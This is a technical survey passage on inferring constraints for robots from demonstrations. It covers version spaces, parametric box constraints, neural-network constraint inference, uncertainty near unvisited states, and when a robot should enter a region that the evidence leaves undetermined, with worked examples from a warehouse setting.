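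| One rectangle | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

These learners all have the same recordings and agree about A. They differ elsewhere because each class of rules groups state-action pairs in its own way, and forbidding a group forbids all its members. Scobee and Sastry use this idea to make all their constraints comparable, treating each state or action as a feature that only it has.

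A ban on one state applies only to that state, but a ban on an action or a feature can extend to places no demonstrator could have reached, such as C. That is useful if someone later takes down the wall. The steepness limit in Chou and colleagues' hillside test generalizes this way, but only because the researchers had told the learner that steepness was the quantity to limit.

### "This cell" or "rough ground"?

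The twenty crossings are overwhelming evidence that A is forbidden. Closing A makes each crossing 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as probable, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 90 million over all twenty. But the crossings barely help distinguish a rule that covers only A from one that covers all rough ground. The broader rule also eliminates the 1% of remaining crossings that would pass through B, so each recorded crossing is only 1/0.99, or about 1.01, times as probable as under the narrower rule. The ratio between the two rules is 1.22 after twenty crossings and 2.7 after a hundred, and it takes about 460 crossings to reach 100. C never adds to the ratio because its visit probability is zero.

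The small difference in likelihood always favors the broader rule, because that rule eliminates every trajectory that a ban on A eliminates. Maximum likelihood therefore never favors the narrower rule unless a demonstration crosses rough ground. If B were also behind a wall, the two rules would have the same likelihood.

The broadest rule is not always right. Noisily rational workers would occasionally use low gear on smooth ground if allowed, so a ban on low gear eliminates slightly more trajectories than a ban on rough ground. Maximum likelihood would therefore pick the ban on low gear from the three rules. The size penalty that Scobee and Sastry consider would not help, because it counts the single states, actions or features in a constraint, and each of the three rules counts as one.

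A learner can use a prior to choose between them. Suppose that, among rules that would explain the detour around A, bans on a particular spot are four times as common as bans on a type of ground. The probability of the rough-ground rule is then 20% before the learner sees any crossings and 23% after it sees twenty, so the answer comes almost entirely from the prior.

Demonstrations elsewhere can also help distinguish a ban on all rough ground from a ban on A alone. If one worker pushes a cart across B, the hard ban on rough ground is wrong, but A may still be closed. Broad rules are generally vulnerable in this way, because a visit to any member of the group refutes them. If workers instead have an errand whose direct route crosses B, and 60% would take that route if they could, five detours around B favor the rough-ground rule over a ban on A alone by a factor of about 98.

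Separate bans on A and B would explain those detours equally well, but would be more of a coincidence. If each single-cell ban and the rough-ground rule has an independent prior probability of 1 in 100, the two bans together have a prior of 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for the rough-ground rule. A learner that can request demonstrations, like the one in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, could ask for an errand across B, but no such errand exists for C while the wall stands.

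### Settling distant points with a known shape

Roughness is usually a matter of degree. Suppose the learner knows that the rule forbids bumps above some height, and that the highest bump in A is 7 cm. If the workers rolled over bumps of up to 3 cm elsewhere, the limit must be at least 3 cm and less than 7 cm. Every cell with bumps no higher than 3 cm is guaranteed safe, even if nobody has been near it. B is guaranteed unsafe if it has a 9 cm bump, and C is undetermined if its highest bump is 5 cm.

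This is a parametric constraint: the learner knows the form of the rule but not the numbers in it. Chou and colleagues (2019) write such a rule as a function *g*(*k*, θ), where *k* is a point in the space the rule applies to, such as positions or bump heights, and θ stands for the unknown numbers. The point is forbidden if *g* is zero or less. As with grid cells, θ must permit every point of every demonstration and forbid at least one point on every trajectory with a lower objective value.

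θ is one number for the bumps and four numbers for a rectangle with sides parallel to the walls, one for the position of each side.

If the learner assumes that the forbidden region is a single rectangle with sides running north-south and east-west, a few points can classify much of the floor. Suppose two points must be forbidden because workers passed up better routes through them. One is 2 m east and 2 m north of a corner of the hall, and the other is 8 m east and 6 m north. Any rectangle containing both also contains the 24 square metres that have these points at opposite corners, so that whole area is guaranteed unsafe. Now suppose a worker has walked through the point 9 m east and 4 m north. Everything 9 m or more to the east is then guaranteed safe, however far north or south it is, because a rectangle containing both forbidden points and anywhere that far east would also contain the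 point where the worker walked.

A learner that knows which family of shapes a forbidden region belongs to can also get around the limit on proving that the region's interior is forbidden. Chou and colleagues show that such a learner can prove at most what follows from the outer edge being forbidden. If the shape is a rectangle, it follows that the whole interior is forbidden.

The learner can't test every point in a continuous space, so Chou and colleagues' method picks a point and calculates how large a cube around it is guaranteed unsafe or guaranteed safe. For rectangles, the learner can find the guaranteed unsafe region faster by starting from one point in it and searching outward along each axis for the edge.

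If the family contains the true rule, all these guarantees are correct. The true θ satisfies both conditions, so it stays in the version space. The true rule therefore forbids whatever every rule in the version space forbids, and permits whatever they all permit. The proof also requires that the demonstrators be optimal or that the learner can bound their errors.

### Tests on an arm and a quadrotor

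Chou and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint arm. The rule resembled one for carrying a cup to someone without spilling it or coming too close. The permitted region was a box in six dimensions, three for the position of the arm's hand and three for its orientation. Two of the orientation angles had to stay within 1.5 degrees of level. Twelve numbers describe this box, while a grid with twenty cells along each dimension would have 64 million cells.

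The learner received seven computer-generated demonstrations that minimized joint movement. It was correct about every state it labeled as guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe, and the learned box matched the true one almost exactly. A neural network trained on the same data was less accurate, and its accuracy sometimes fell with more demonstrations.

In a second version, a person moved the arm in virtual reality and gave five imperfect demonstrations. The learner treated a trajectory as forbidden only if its cost was less than 90% of the demonstrated trajectory's cost. It still forbade slightly too much. The largest error was a limit it inferred on the third angle, which the true rule didn't restrict. The fifth demonstration used extreme values of that angle and removed most of this error.

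A simulated quadrotor's restrictive dynamics left the neural network with few unsafe trajectories to learn from. But the learner recovered limits on three rotation speeds exactly from two demonstrations, because it was given the fact that the limits formed a box.

Knowing the family of rules narrows the possible answers, but two methods can still choose different rules from it. Zhang and colleagues gave two methods the same family of rules for a running robot, "do not go farther back than θ", where the true limit was −3. Their own method, which uses the conditions for local optimality, estimated −2.98 from one expert run. A version of ICSDICE, which compares how often different behaviors visit each state, had additional recordings but estimated −1.23, which forbids 1.77 units of permitted ground. On the four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues' method forbade too much, while ICSDICE's estimate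 of −3.99 allowed about one unit of forbidden ground.

### Adding shapes until they fit

Often nobody knows the shape of the forbidden region in advance, so Chou and colleagues build the region from simple pieces, usually boxes. The learner first looks for a position and size for one box that satisfy all the conditions. If there are none, it tries two boxes, then three, and stops at the smallest number that fits.

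In one test, the forbidden region was U-shaped and took three boxes to describe. Two boxes were enough to fit the first two demonstrations, but after the second, the learner wrongly labeled some permitted ground as guaranteed unsafe. No arrangement of two boxes could also fit the third demonstration, so the learner added another box. The false guarantees disappeared, but the learner could now guarantee less of the area. After six demonstrations, the three fitted boxes matched the U exactly, although the learner still couldn't prove that all of it was forbidden.

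A learner that uses too few boxes to describe a forbidden region can wrongly mark safe floor as guaranteed unsafe. Suppose the region is L-shaped and the learner knows that the tips of both arms are forbidden. If it may use only one box, that box must contain both tips, so it also covers the open floor between the arms, and the learner marks this floor as guaranteed unsafe. The learner can discover the mistake only if a worker walks across that floor, because then no single box fits the data and it adds a second.

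False guarantees of safety arise in the same way. In the yard, the true region needs three rectangles because it consists of three separate cells, but one rectangle fits the twenty crossings, so the procedure stops at one and reports that B and C are guaranteed safe. If the learner had allowed for a second rectangle, that rectangle could have covered B, C or neither, so both cells would have been undetermined.

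Chou and colleagues prove that using too many boxes never makes a guarantee false, because the extra boxes can be empty, so the true region remains among the candidates. Extra boxes only reduce how much the learner can guarantee. They therefore suggest using any known upper limit on the number of boxes, even a very generous one. The learner can't work out such a limit from demonstrations, because there may always be another forbidden patch that didn't affect any of them.

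They also prove that every box the procedure adds overlaps the true forbidden region. If one didn't, the learner could remove it and still fit the data with fewer boxes. But a box can still be too large, and a forbidden patch, like B, can still have no box.

In another test, the region was a diagonal letter I, which no finite number of upright boxes can match exactly. The learner needed three boxes after one demonstration, five after two, six after three and still six after four. So a stable number of boxes doesn't show that the learner has found the right shape.

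The demonstrations in these tests were chosen to be informative. When Chou and colleagues repeated the U-shaped test with 35 random pairs of starts and goals, the learner could identify with certainty more of the permitted area but less of the forbidden area. Many of the routes never came near the U, so they added visited states but few unused shortcuts.

### When a feature is missing

A learner can also have many rules to choose from but lack the right one. Suppose it has no measure of roughness but records which cells are in the shade. A is in the shade, and every cell the workers visited is in the sun. The learner can explain the detours perfectly by forbidding shade. It will then keep carts off smooth ground under an awning and send them across B, which is sunny.

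Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, study this problem for objectives rather than constraints. In their example, a person pushes a robot arm down so that it will carry cups close to the table, but none of the objectives the robot can represent includes distance from the table. Keeping a probability for each objective does not solve the problem, because the probabilities only compare the available objectives with one another.

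They solve this by inferring both the objective and β, the number that describes how closely a person sticks to the goal. The robot uses the exponential model to calculate how probable the person's behavior is under each combination of objective and β, then updates its beliefs. If some objective makes the behavior look sensible, high values of β become more probable. If none does, the best explanation is a low β for every objective, meaning that the person acts almost at random. The robot can then learn less from that person's input instead of confidently adopting a wrong objective.

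The same check would catch some mistakes in the yard. Suppose a learner can forbid only the four moves and, for simplicity, there are two routes, one of four steps and one of six. For any β above zero, the model predicts that workers usually take the short route. They never do, so the best fit is β = 0, which makes the routes equally likely. Even then, the probability of twenty detours in a row is about one in a million. Such a poor fit is a good reason to suspect that the class lacks a rule it needs.

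But the check wouldn't catch the learner that forbids shade, because the detours look entirely sensible under that rule. It also wouldn't catch the learner that forbids only A. Similarly, Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise if another objective explains the person's behavior fairly well. They expect this to happen more often with larger hypothesis classes. The robot would need much more input, and more variety in it, to eventually be left with no hypothesis that explains it all.

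Chou and colleagues' method faces the same ambiguity when no rule in its family fits. The learner can add another box, which assumes that the family was too small, or leave unexplained a few of the trajectories that score better than the demonstrations, which assumes that the demonstrators were not quite optimal. The failure to fit does not show which assumption is right.

### Rules about the order of events

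Some rules restrict when people may enter a place. Suppose workers must scan a badge before entering a cold store. The recordings show people in every part of the building and include many visits to the cold store, but no run in which someone enters it before scanning. A learner that can forbid only states and actions has to conclude that the cold store is open, so it will let a robot enter without scanning.

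One remedy is to include in the state whether the worker has scanned a badge. Being in the cold store without having scanned is then an ordinary state that nobody visits, and a likelihood ratio can measure the evidence that it is forbidden. This works only if the designer already suspects that badges matter.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) searches for such rules among formulas of temporal logic, which combines conditions such as "the distance to the blue area is above 0.25" with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The search keeps a collection of formulas and repeatedly swaps parts between them or changes them at random. A formula scores well if it rejects many runs made by policies from earlier rounds, but it scores zero if it rejects even one demonstration. The score also includes a penalty for length.

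The method then trains a new policy to earn as much reward as possible while obeying the best formula, and uses that policy's runs in the next round. Kim and colleagues use the same kind of game between behavior and constraints. For this training, the method expands the state to include a record of progress through the formula, much like the note about the badge.

In one test, a simulated agent had to avoid red areas throughout and avoid blue areas until it had reached a green one. From twenty demonstrations, the method recovered a rule with nearly the right structure and distances. The learned rule required a distance of 0.205 from red instead of 0.2 and 0.267 from blue instead of 0.25, and it counted green as reached at 0.081 instead of 0.08. Of the runs that obeyed the learned rule, 1.3% broke the true one. In a second test, where the agent had to visit red, green and blue in that order,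 18.5% of the runs that obeyed the learned rule broke the true one.

Cho and colleagues compared their method with five others on these two tasks and two more, wiping a surface and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. Three of the five could only penalize states and actions, while the other two learned rewards for successive stages of a task. All five received the features that the true rules used, so they had the necessary information about distances and contact.

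In new environments, the five methods broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except for one stage-based method on the wiping task, which had a lower rate but often got stuck at the start. A run counts as a violation if it breaks the rule at any step, so these rates don't distinguish a brief slip from ignoring the rule altogether.

Cho and colleagues' method had the lowest violation rate on every task, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs when inserting the peg into holes at new angles. The violations were small on average. The researchers give an example of a learned formula for this task, and only 11.2% of the runs that obeyed it broke the true rule. Most of the violations therefore probably came from policy training, which accepts some violations in exchange for reward, rather than from a wrong formula.

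A learner that can express order can also more easily find rules that don't exist. For the ten numbers that describe the state in the colored-area tests, the search starts with 860 basic formulas before combining any, and some may fit twenty demonstrations by accident. Suppose all twenty recorded workers pass the coffee machine before they enter the cold store. If half of them would have gone to the cold store first without a rule about coffee, the likelihood ratio for such a rule is about a million. If the machine stands in the only corridor to the cold store, the ratio is 1, because the workers would pass it with or without a rule.

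## What does a neural network forbid where it has no data?

A learner that uses cells, boxes or logical formulas can forbid only what they can describe, whatever data it sees. A neural network is much less limited. With enough units, it can represent a boundary of almost any shape, so what it forbids where it has no data depends on its architecture and training.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Anwar and colleagues, introduced neural networks to constraint inference. In their example, a lion sits on the shorter of two bridges, but the simulator doesn't include the lion, so the network has to infer from the expert's detour that the bridge is forbidden.

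### From visits to scores

The network gives every state-action pair a score ζ(*s*, *a*) between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means that the pair is permitted. The score of a whole run, ζ(ξ), is the product of the scores of its steps. Training looks for the scores that maximize

average over demonstrations of [β*R*(ξ) + log ζ(ξ)] − log Σ exp(β*R*(ξ)) ζ(ξ)

where the sum covers all trajectories. This is the logarithm of a demonstration's probability under the exponential model, with the score in place of a strict yes or no. Raising the scores of demonstrated runs increases the first part, and lowering the scores of other runs shrinks the sum.

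Nobody can list every trajectory of a robot with continuous joints, so the method works from samples. It adjusts the network's weights in the direction

average over demonstrations of ∇log ζ(ξ) − average over the learner's runs of ∇log ζ(ξ)

where ∇ is the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The learner is a second network, which reinforcement learning trains to earn as much reward as it can under the current scores. In each round, the learner practices and records some runs. The update then raises the scores of steps the demonstrators took and lowers the scores of steps the learner took. Kim and colleagues later described the same alternation as a game.

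A large network can fit a small dataset too closely, so Malik and colleagues also subtract a penalty on the size of the constraint:

δ × Σ (1 − ζ(ξ))

The sum covers the demonstrations and the learner's runs, and the penalty pulls their scores toward 1. The researchers set δ to 0.5 or 0.6. If the penalty averages over the learner's runs as the gradient does, it cancels at most a fraction δ of the downward push on the score of a step that only the learner takes, so the score still falls, but more slowly.

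### Three zones

State-action pairs fall into a demonstrated zone, a learner-only zone and an unvisited zone, where neither the demonstrators nor the learner go.

In the demonstrated zone, the push on a score depends on the difference between the demonstrators' visit rate and the learner's. The score rises if the demonstrators visit more often than the learner and falls if they visit less often. Suppose the reward predicts that 60% of crossings use aisle 1, but workers use it on only 20%. In the exponential model, the aisle's score falls to about 0.17, where the learner also uses it on 20% of crossings. With a cutoff of 0.5, the network would classify the aisle as forbidden although people walk through it every day. When the visit rates match, the two pushes cancel and only the size penalty keeps the score up.

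In the learner-only zone, the score falls and the learner soon stops going there, so nothing pushes the score down any further. A table with a separate entry for each cell would keep the low score, but a network uses the same weights everywhere, so a later update for one place can raise the score in another. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, call this constraint forgetting. They ran Malik and colleagues' method on a simulated robot that had to go around an obstacle. By round 18, the network had found most of the forbidden area. By round 26, the learner was following nearly the same paths as the demonstrators, and the network no longer marked part of that area as forbidden. By round 30, the learner was breaking the rule again. To counter this, Peng and Billard store the states with the lowest scores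 in each round and keep using them as examples.

The objective does not refer directly to pairs in the unvisited zone, because they appear in neither average nor in the size penalty. In theory, this zone should contain only places the learner cannot reach, since the exponential model gives every possible run some probability. But the learner makes a limited number of runs and settles on the routes with the highest reward, so it can miss places it could reach. A bonus for random behavior could spread its visits, but Malik and colleagues set the weight of that bonus to zero in their experiments.

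### One corridor, four answers

Suppose a robot starts at the 10 m mark of a 30 m corridor and is rewarded for moving toward the far end. The demonstrators always turn back at 15 m, while the learner gets as far as 20 m in the time available. Neither goes below 10 m, so the data cover only the stretch from 10 to 20 m. They support high scores from 10 to 15 m and low scores from 15 to 20 m.

A very small network could take the position *x* as input and return 1/(1 + exp(*x* − 15)). Another could take the distance from the 12.5 m mark and return 1/(1 + exp(|*x* − 12.5| − 2.5)). Both put the visited stretches on the correct side of 0.5. The table compares them with a list of scores, one per metre, that training changes only where there are visits.

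| Model | 5 m | 12 m | 18 m | 28 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position as input | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Distance from 12.5 m as input | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Separate scores, starting at 0.5 | 0.50 | near 1 | near 0 | 0.50 |
| Separate scores, starting at 0.9 | 0.90 | near 1 | near 0 | 0.90 |

At 5 m, the first network classifies the floor as permitted and the second classifies it as forbidden, both with near certainty. The networks differ only in the choice of input. The lists of scores keep their starting values.

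In larger networks, the score far from the data also depends on the type of unit. Malik and colleagues use tanh units, which level off for large inputs, so the score settles at some constant. Peng and Billard use leaky ReLU units, which continue as straight lines, so the score usually heads toward 0 or 1. Weight decay, a common form of regularization that shrinks all the weights, pulls scores toward 0.5 everywhere.

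Choosing the right inputs can make a network extrapolate correctly. Malik and colleagues' four-legged robot has a 113-number state, and the rule forbade any position below −3 along one axis. To transfer the constraint to a simple point robot, they retrained the network on the two position coordinates alone, since the other numbers described the first robot's body. A network with only those inputs can't classify a state as forbidden because of an unusual leg angle.

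### Counting the learner's visits as unlabeled

A run that collects more reward than the demonstrators did may break a rule at only a few steps, but Malik and colleagues' update lowers the score of every step. Peng and Billard instead use positive-unlabeled learning, which trains a classifier on examples known to be positive and an unlabeled mix of positive and negative examples. They treat the demonstrated states as positive, since those are permitted, and the learner's states as unlabeled.

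Their method with the memory of low-scoring states relies on an assumption called "selected completely at random". It says that every permitted state has the same chance *f* of being a demonstrated example. It follows that

Pr(demonstrated | *s*) = *f* × Pr(permitted | *s*)

A classifier that separates demonstrated states from the learner's states estimates the left side. Dividing this estimate by *f* gives the chance that a state is permitted, so the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.5*f*. For example, if the demonstrators and the learner provide equal numbers of examples on every patch of permitted floor, *f* is 0.5. The classifier then outputs about 0.5 on permitted floor and 0 on forbidden floor, and a cutoff of 0.25 separates the two. Peng and Billard set the cutoff by hand to 0.2 or 0.3 in their experiments.

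The assumption fails when demonstrators skip safe places that the learner visits. Suppose aisle 4 is 20 m long and a damaged rack closes only the middle 2 m. Workers have no reason to enter the other 18 m, which are now dead ends, but a learner that ignores the rack goes straight through. The assumption gives the safe floor in the aisle a chance *f* of being a demonstrated example, but the actual chance is 0. The classifier therefore scores the whole aisle near 0, and no cutoff can separate the rack from the floor around it.

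In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) drop the assumption. They first label a learner's state as reliably forbidden if its distance from the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. They then train the classifier on the demonstrated states and the reliably forbidden ones, including those from earlier rounds, and mostly leave out the learner's other states. This also stops the update from lowering the scores of demonstrated states.

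The result depends heavily on the threshold. In the example, workers walk past both ends of aisle 4, so its midpoint is 10 m from the nearest demonstrated state. A threshold of 5 m marks the middle 10 m as forbidden, although the rack covers only 2 m. A threshold of 9 m marks exactly the rack, and one above 10 m marks nothing. The method replaces one assumption about the demonstrators with another, which is that places far from their paths are forbidden if a profitable run crosses them. Peng and Billard acknowledge that choosing the threshold is difficult and that, with a threshold of zero, the method forbids nearly every state the demonstrators did not visit.

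The method also discards runs that did not earn more than the demonstration from the same starting point. To allow for imperfect demonstrators, it keeps a run only if (1 − δ) times its reward is at least the demonstration's reward, where δ is the allowed shortfall. This makes the test stricter when rewards are positive, but in the robot arm tests the reward was minus the path length. With δ = 0.03, the formula would keep a 10.2 m route when the demonstrated one was 10 m, because 0.97 × (−10.2) is about −9.9, which is above −10. Taken literally, the formula therefore keeps some routes that are longer than the demonstrated one and so are no evidence of a rule.

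Even so, the two-step method did better than Malik and colleagues' method on the arm. It learned from four demonstrations in two dimensions and ten in three, and its violations fell to almost zero in both tasks. Malik and colleagues' method put some demonstrated states in the forbidden region. In a third test, the unknown rule limited the arm's speed. With the two-step method, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions was 0.87, where 1 is perfect, and the arm broke the rule on 3.5% of steps. With Malik and colleagues' method, the overlap was 0.77 and the arm broke the rule on 28% of steps. On a simulated two-legged robot with an 18-number state, the two-step method had the best overlap but only the second-lowest violation rate.

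Part of the safety came from forbidding too much. In another comparison on the three-dimensional task, the learned region covered 94% of the truly forbidden space, but only 48% of the learned region was truly forbidden, so it was about twice as large as it should have been. A different way of controlling the arm reduced violations from 0.47% to 0.15% of steps, but the learned region grew to about 2.4 times the true size.

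### What the tests measure

Most researchers judge a learned constraint by how a new learner behaves under it. Malik and colleagues compared their method with a plain classifier and a variant of an imitation method that adds log ζ to the reward. When they transferred the constraints to the point robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs, only their method reached the experts' reward. With the other two methods, the robots never broke the rule but earned less than a robot that ignored it. Malik and colleagues concluded that these methods forbade too many pairs.

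The way the learner uses the scores can produce a similar result. Peng and Billard reran another of these comparisons, on the two-legged robot, with the original code. The classifier identified the forbidden region about as accurately as Malik and colleagues' method. But it outputs 0.5 wherever the learner and the demonstrators go equally often, and training counted this as half a violation. Since the permitted total was zero, the penalty for violations kept rising and the robot earned less reward. When only scores below 0.2 counted as violations, the difference in reward disappeared. Peng and Billard did not repeat the transfer tests, so it is unclear whether the same fault explains those results.

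*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced a common set of tests using five simulated robots and a highway. The robots had to stay on one side of a line. On the highway, a car had to stay below 40 m/s or keep at least 20 m from other vehicles. The traffic came from 3,041 recorded scenes. Nobody knows exactly which rules human drivers follow, so the researchers trained artificial experts under known rules and used their runs as demonstrations.

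They tested the three methods from Malik and colleagues' comparison and their own, VICRL, which learns a distribution of scores for each pair. They measured the share of runs that broke the rule, shown in the table, and the reward each run collected before its first violation.

| Task | Imitation variant | Classifier | Malik and colleagues | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
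| Four-legged robot | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |
| Highway, speed | 14% | 33% | 31% | 24% |
| Highway, distance | 19% | 33% | 41% | 31% |

The imitation variant often had few violations, but it earned much less reward than VICRL on most tasks. VICRL earned the most reward on four of the seven. When some demonstrations broke the rule, Malik and colleagues' method was the most robust, though its performance dropped sharply once 80% of them did.

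Liu and colleagues write that if no expert visited some places, it is reasonable to infer that they are unsafe. The inference is fair in these tests because the researchers chose each limit so that an agent unaware of it would tend to break it. The forbidden places are therefore attractive, and the learner goes there. The tests reveal little about places that neither the experts nor the learner visits, where a network could forbid half the floor without changing either measure.

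A later paper, *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, casts doubt on whether the extra machinery helps. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth subtract the learned penalty directly from the reward. They drop the adjustable weight on violations, because a network that can output penalties of any size can learn the weight as part of the penalty. On the benchmark's five robots, an improved version of this simpler method collected more reward than Malik and colleagues' method and generally broke the rules less often. Some of the improvement may come from using a different reinforcement learning algorithm, and results varied widely between training runs.

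The change that helped most was Hugessen and colleagues' new penalty, the average squared cost on the demonstrated states. The penalty makes sense for those states, whose cost should be zero, but it doesn't limit the cost the network assigns to unvisited states.

### Scores near one half

An uncertain network may give many unfamiliar steps a score near 0.5. Papadopoulos and Vouros warn that a learner may still take such steps if the reward is high enough. In the exponential model, each score of 0.5 halves a run's probability, equivalent to losing log 2, or about 0.69 points of reward. A shortcut with ten such steps loses 6.9 points, so the model favors it over a permitted detour that earns 8 points less. Recording the same shortcut at twice the rate would double the number of steps and raise the loss to 13.9 points, so the model would favor the detour even though the floor had not changed.

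Multiplying the scores can also be too strict. If each of a hundred steps scores 0.99, the run scores 0.37, and a single step near 0 brings the whole run's score close to 0. After such a step, the learner gains almost nothing by returning to states like those in the demonstrations.

Their method, SafeQIL, evaluates steps one at a time instead of inferring a constraint. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability φ that a state belongs to the demonstrations. Each step then earns

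φ × (task reward) + (1 − φ) × log φ

If the task reward is 1, the agent receives 0.89 in a state with φ = 0.9, 0.15 in one with φ = 0.5 and about −2 in one with φ = 0.1. An agent that has strayed can therefore still increase its total reward by going back. SafeQIL also discourages the learner from assigning a higher value to a step in an unfamiliar state than to the step in the most similar demonstrated state.

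Papadopoulos and Vouros tested the method on four simulated tasks, using 40 demonstrations per task that a person recorded with a keyboard. The table gives the average safety cost of a run, with the reward in parentheses. They ran Malik and colleagues' method with two settings, and the table shows the one with the lower safety cost.

| Task | No constraint | Malik and colleagues | VICRL | SafeQIL | Person |
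|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49 (27.5) | 43 (−0.5) | 63 (21.9) | 34 (5.3) | 0 (11.4) |
| Circle within walls | 392 (58.8) | 34 (8.2) | 5 (26.3) | 29 (27.1) | 0 (24.3) |
| Press buttons | 299 (19.5) | 146 (−15.8) | 35 (−14.1) | 70 (−3.8) | 0 (14.1) |
| Push a box | 245 (1.5) | 179 (1.2) | 56 (−9.1) | 57 (−0.6) | 0 (7.5) |

SafeQIL was safer than Malik and colleagues' method on every task. VICRL was at least as safe as SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, but earned far less reward when the robot had to press buttons or push a box. All the methods did much worse than the person, who never incurred any cost. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and SafeQIL's cost on the button task varied by about as much as its average.

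On two of the tasks, nearly every method generally did worse when the researchers raised the number of demonstrations from 40 to as many as 320, even though more demonstrations should leave fewer states unvisited. The researchers suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted over several days, so that similar states came with conflicting actions.

SafeQIL still needs a reliable φ in unfamiliar states, and Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the discriminator may be wrong there. They add one regularizer that applies to unvisited states. It picks random points on the straight lines between demonstrated states and the learner's states, and encourages φ to change at a steady rate there. This controls how steeply the score changes between known states, but it doesn't indicate what is safe there, and it doesn't cover states beyond the known ones.

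CF-KKT, the method by Zhang and colleagues, also has an unvisited zone, which neither the demonstrations nor the method's simulated better routes reach.

### Is the network uncertain where it has no data?

A classifier can output a score of 0.5 where data are missing, but it also outputs 0.5 where it has thousands of examples, half from the demonstrators and half from the learner. A method can tell these cases apart only if it represents uncertainty about the score itself.

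On a small grid, Bayes' rule correctly leaves a cell's probability of being forbidden at its prior value if no likely route crosses that cell. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar's method estimates these probabilities by sampling many possible sets of forbidden states. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that this takes too much computation when states are continuous.

VICRL approximates the same idea with a network that outputs two positive numbers, *a* and *b*, for each pair. These define a beta distribution, a curve over possible scores from 0 to 1. Its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and it becomes narrower as the two numbers grow. Training balances the fit to the demonstrations against a penalty for departing from a prior distribution. To make the penalty easier to compute, Liu and colleagues add it up only over pairs in the dataset, so training does nothing to keep the distribution close to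 the prior in the unvisited zone.

The network's estimated uncertainty can therefore shrink as its inputs get farther from the data. Suppose that at 18 m in the corridor it outputs *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, which give a mean score of 0.17 with a standard deviation of 0.14. If *b* keeps rising along the same trend and reaches 20 at 28 m, where neither the demonstrators nor the learner has been, the mean falls to 0.05 and the standard deviation falls to 0.05, about a third of its value at 18 m.

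Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also use beta distributions, but for whole runs, and let the user choose a confidence level. They object that the mean may be less restrictive than the true constraint, so they use a lower value. At 90% confidence, this is the value that the true score has a 90% chance of exceeding. With *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the mean is 0.75 and this value is 0.46. With *a* = 30 and *b* = 10, the mean is the same but the value is 0.66.

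Their network outputs larger numbers when it has more demonstrations, so a user can keep collecting them until the constraint is good enough at the chosen confidence. These numbers measure how many demonstrations there are, not how close they come to a given place. Two hundred crossings through aisles 1, 3 and 6 would make the distributions narrower in general, even though they give no information about a storeroom on the other side of the building.

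A third method in the survey by Liu and colleagues measures disagreement. It randomly switches off parts of the network, a technique called dropout, and compares the resulting versions. The measured uncertainty is high if one version gives a run a score of 0.1 and another gives it 0.9, because learning the true answer would show which was closer, and zero if both give it 0.5. This separates doubt about the network from doubt about the outcome, but the versions share most of their weights and can all make the same wrong extrapolation.

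The method also trains the network to reduce this disagreement on runs outside its data, partly by adding artificial runs labeled permitted or forbidden. That may make the learner's behavior more reliable. However, no demonstrator made the artificial runs, so reducing disagreement about them gives no new evidence of what the rules allow.

Gaussian processes behave more predictably. With the usual settings, their estimates return to the prior and their uncertainty grows with distance from the data. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses this uncertainty to choose which demonstrations to request. The user still has to choose how quickly the uncertainty grows or fit that rate to the data. If one observation reduces uncertainty about everything within 10 m, a Gaussian process can be as overconfident about aisle 4 as any neural network.

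## Should a region be treated as safe or unsafe when the demonstrations do not settle it?

When a robot has a task in a region that the demonstrations leave undetermined, many methods use a fixed rule to decide whether it enters. Under the default-unsafe convention, the robot treats the region as forbidden until something shows that it is permitted, and under the default-safe convention, it treats the region as permitted until something shows otherwise.

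Each convention merges the question of how likely a region is to be forbidden with the question of what to do given that probability. The learner can estimate the probability from missing visits, but the right action also depends on what the robot gains in a permitted region and what harm it does in a forbidden one. Suppose two robots each estimate a 10% probability that aisle 4 is closed. If a mistake would scratch a wheel on the first robot but bring a rack down on the second, the first should probably go in and the second should not.

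### When is it worth going in?

Let *q* be the probability that the region is forbidden. Compared with staying out, entering gains *G* if the region is permitted and loses *H* if it is forbidden. Entering is worthwhile on average if

(1 − *q*)*G* > *qH*, which means *q* < *G* / (*G* + *H*)

With a gain of 1 and a harm of 50, the robot should enter only if *q* is below 1/51, or about 2%. With a harm of 2, the threshold rises to one third. The last column of the table assumes a prior of 1 in 100 and a nominal visit probability of 0.3, as in earlier examples.

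| Harm, for a gain of 1 | Enter if the probability of a prohibition is below | Runs without a visit before the robot should stay out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 15 |
| 2 | 33% | 11 |
| 10 | 9% | 7 |
| 50 | 2% | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 |

In the last row, the prior is already above the threshold, so the robot should stay out before it has seen a single recording.

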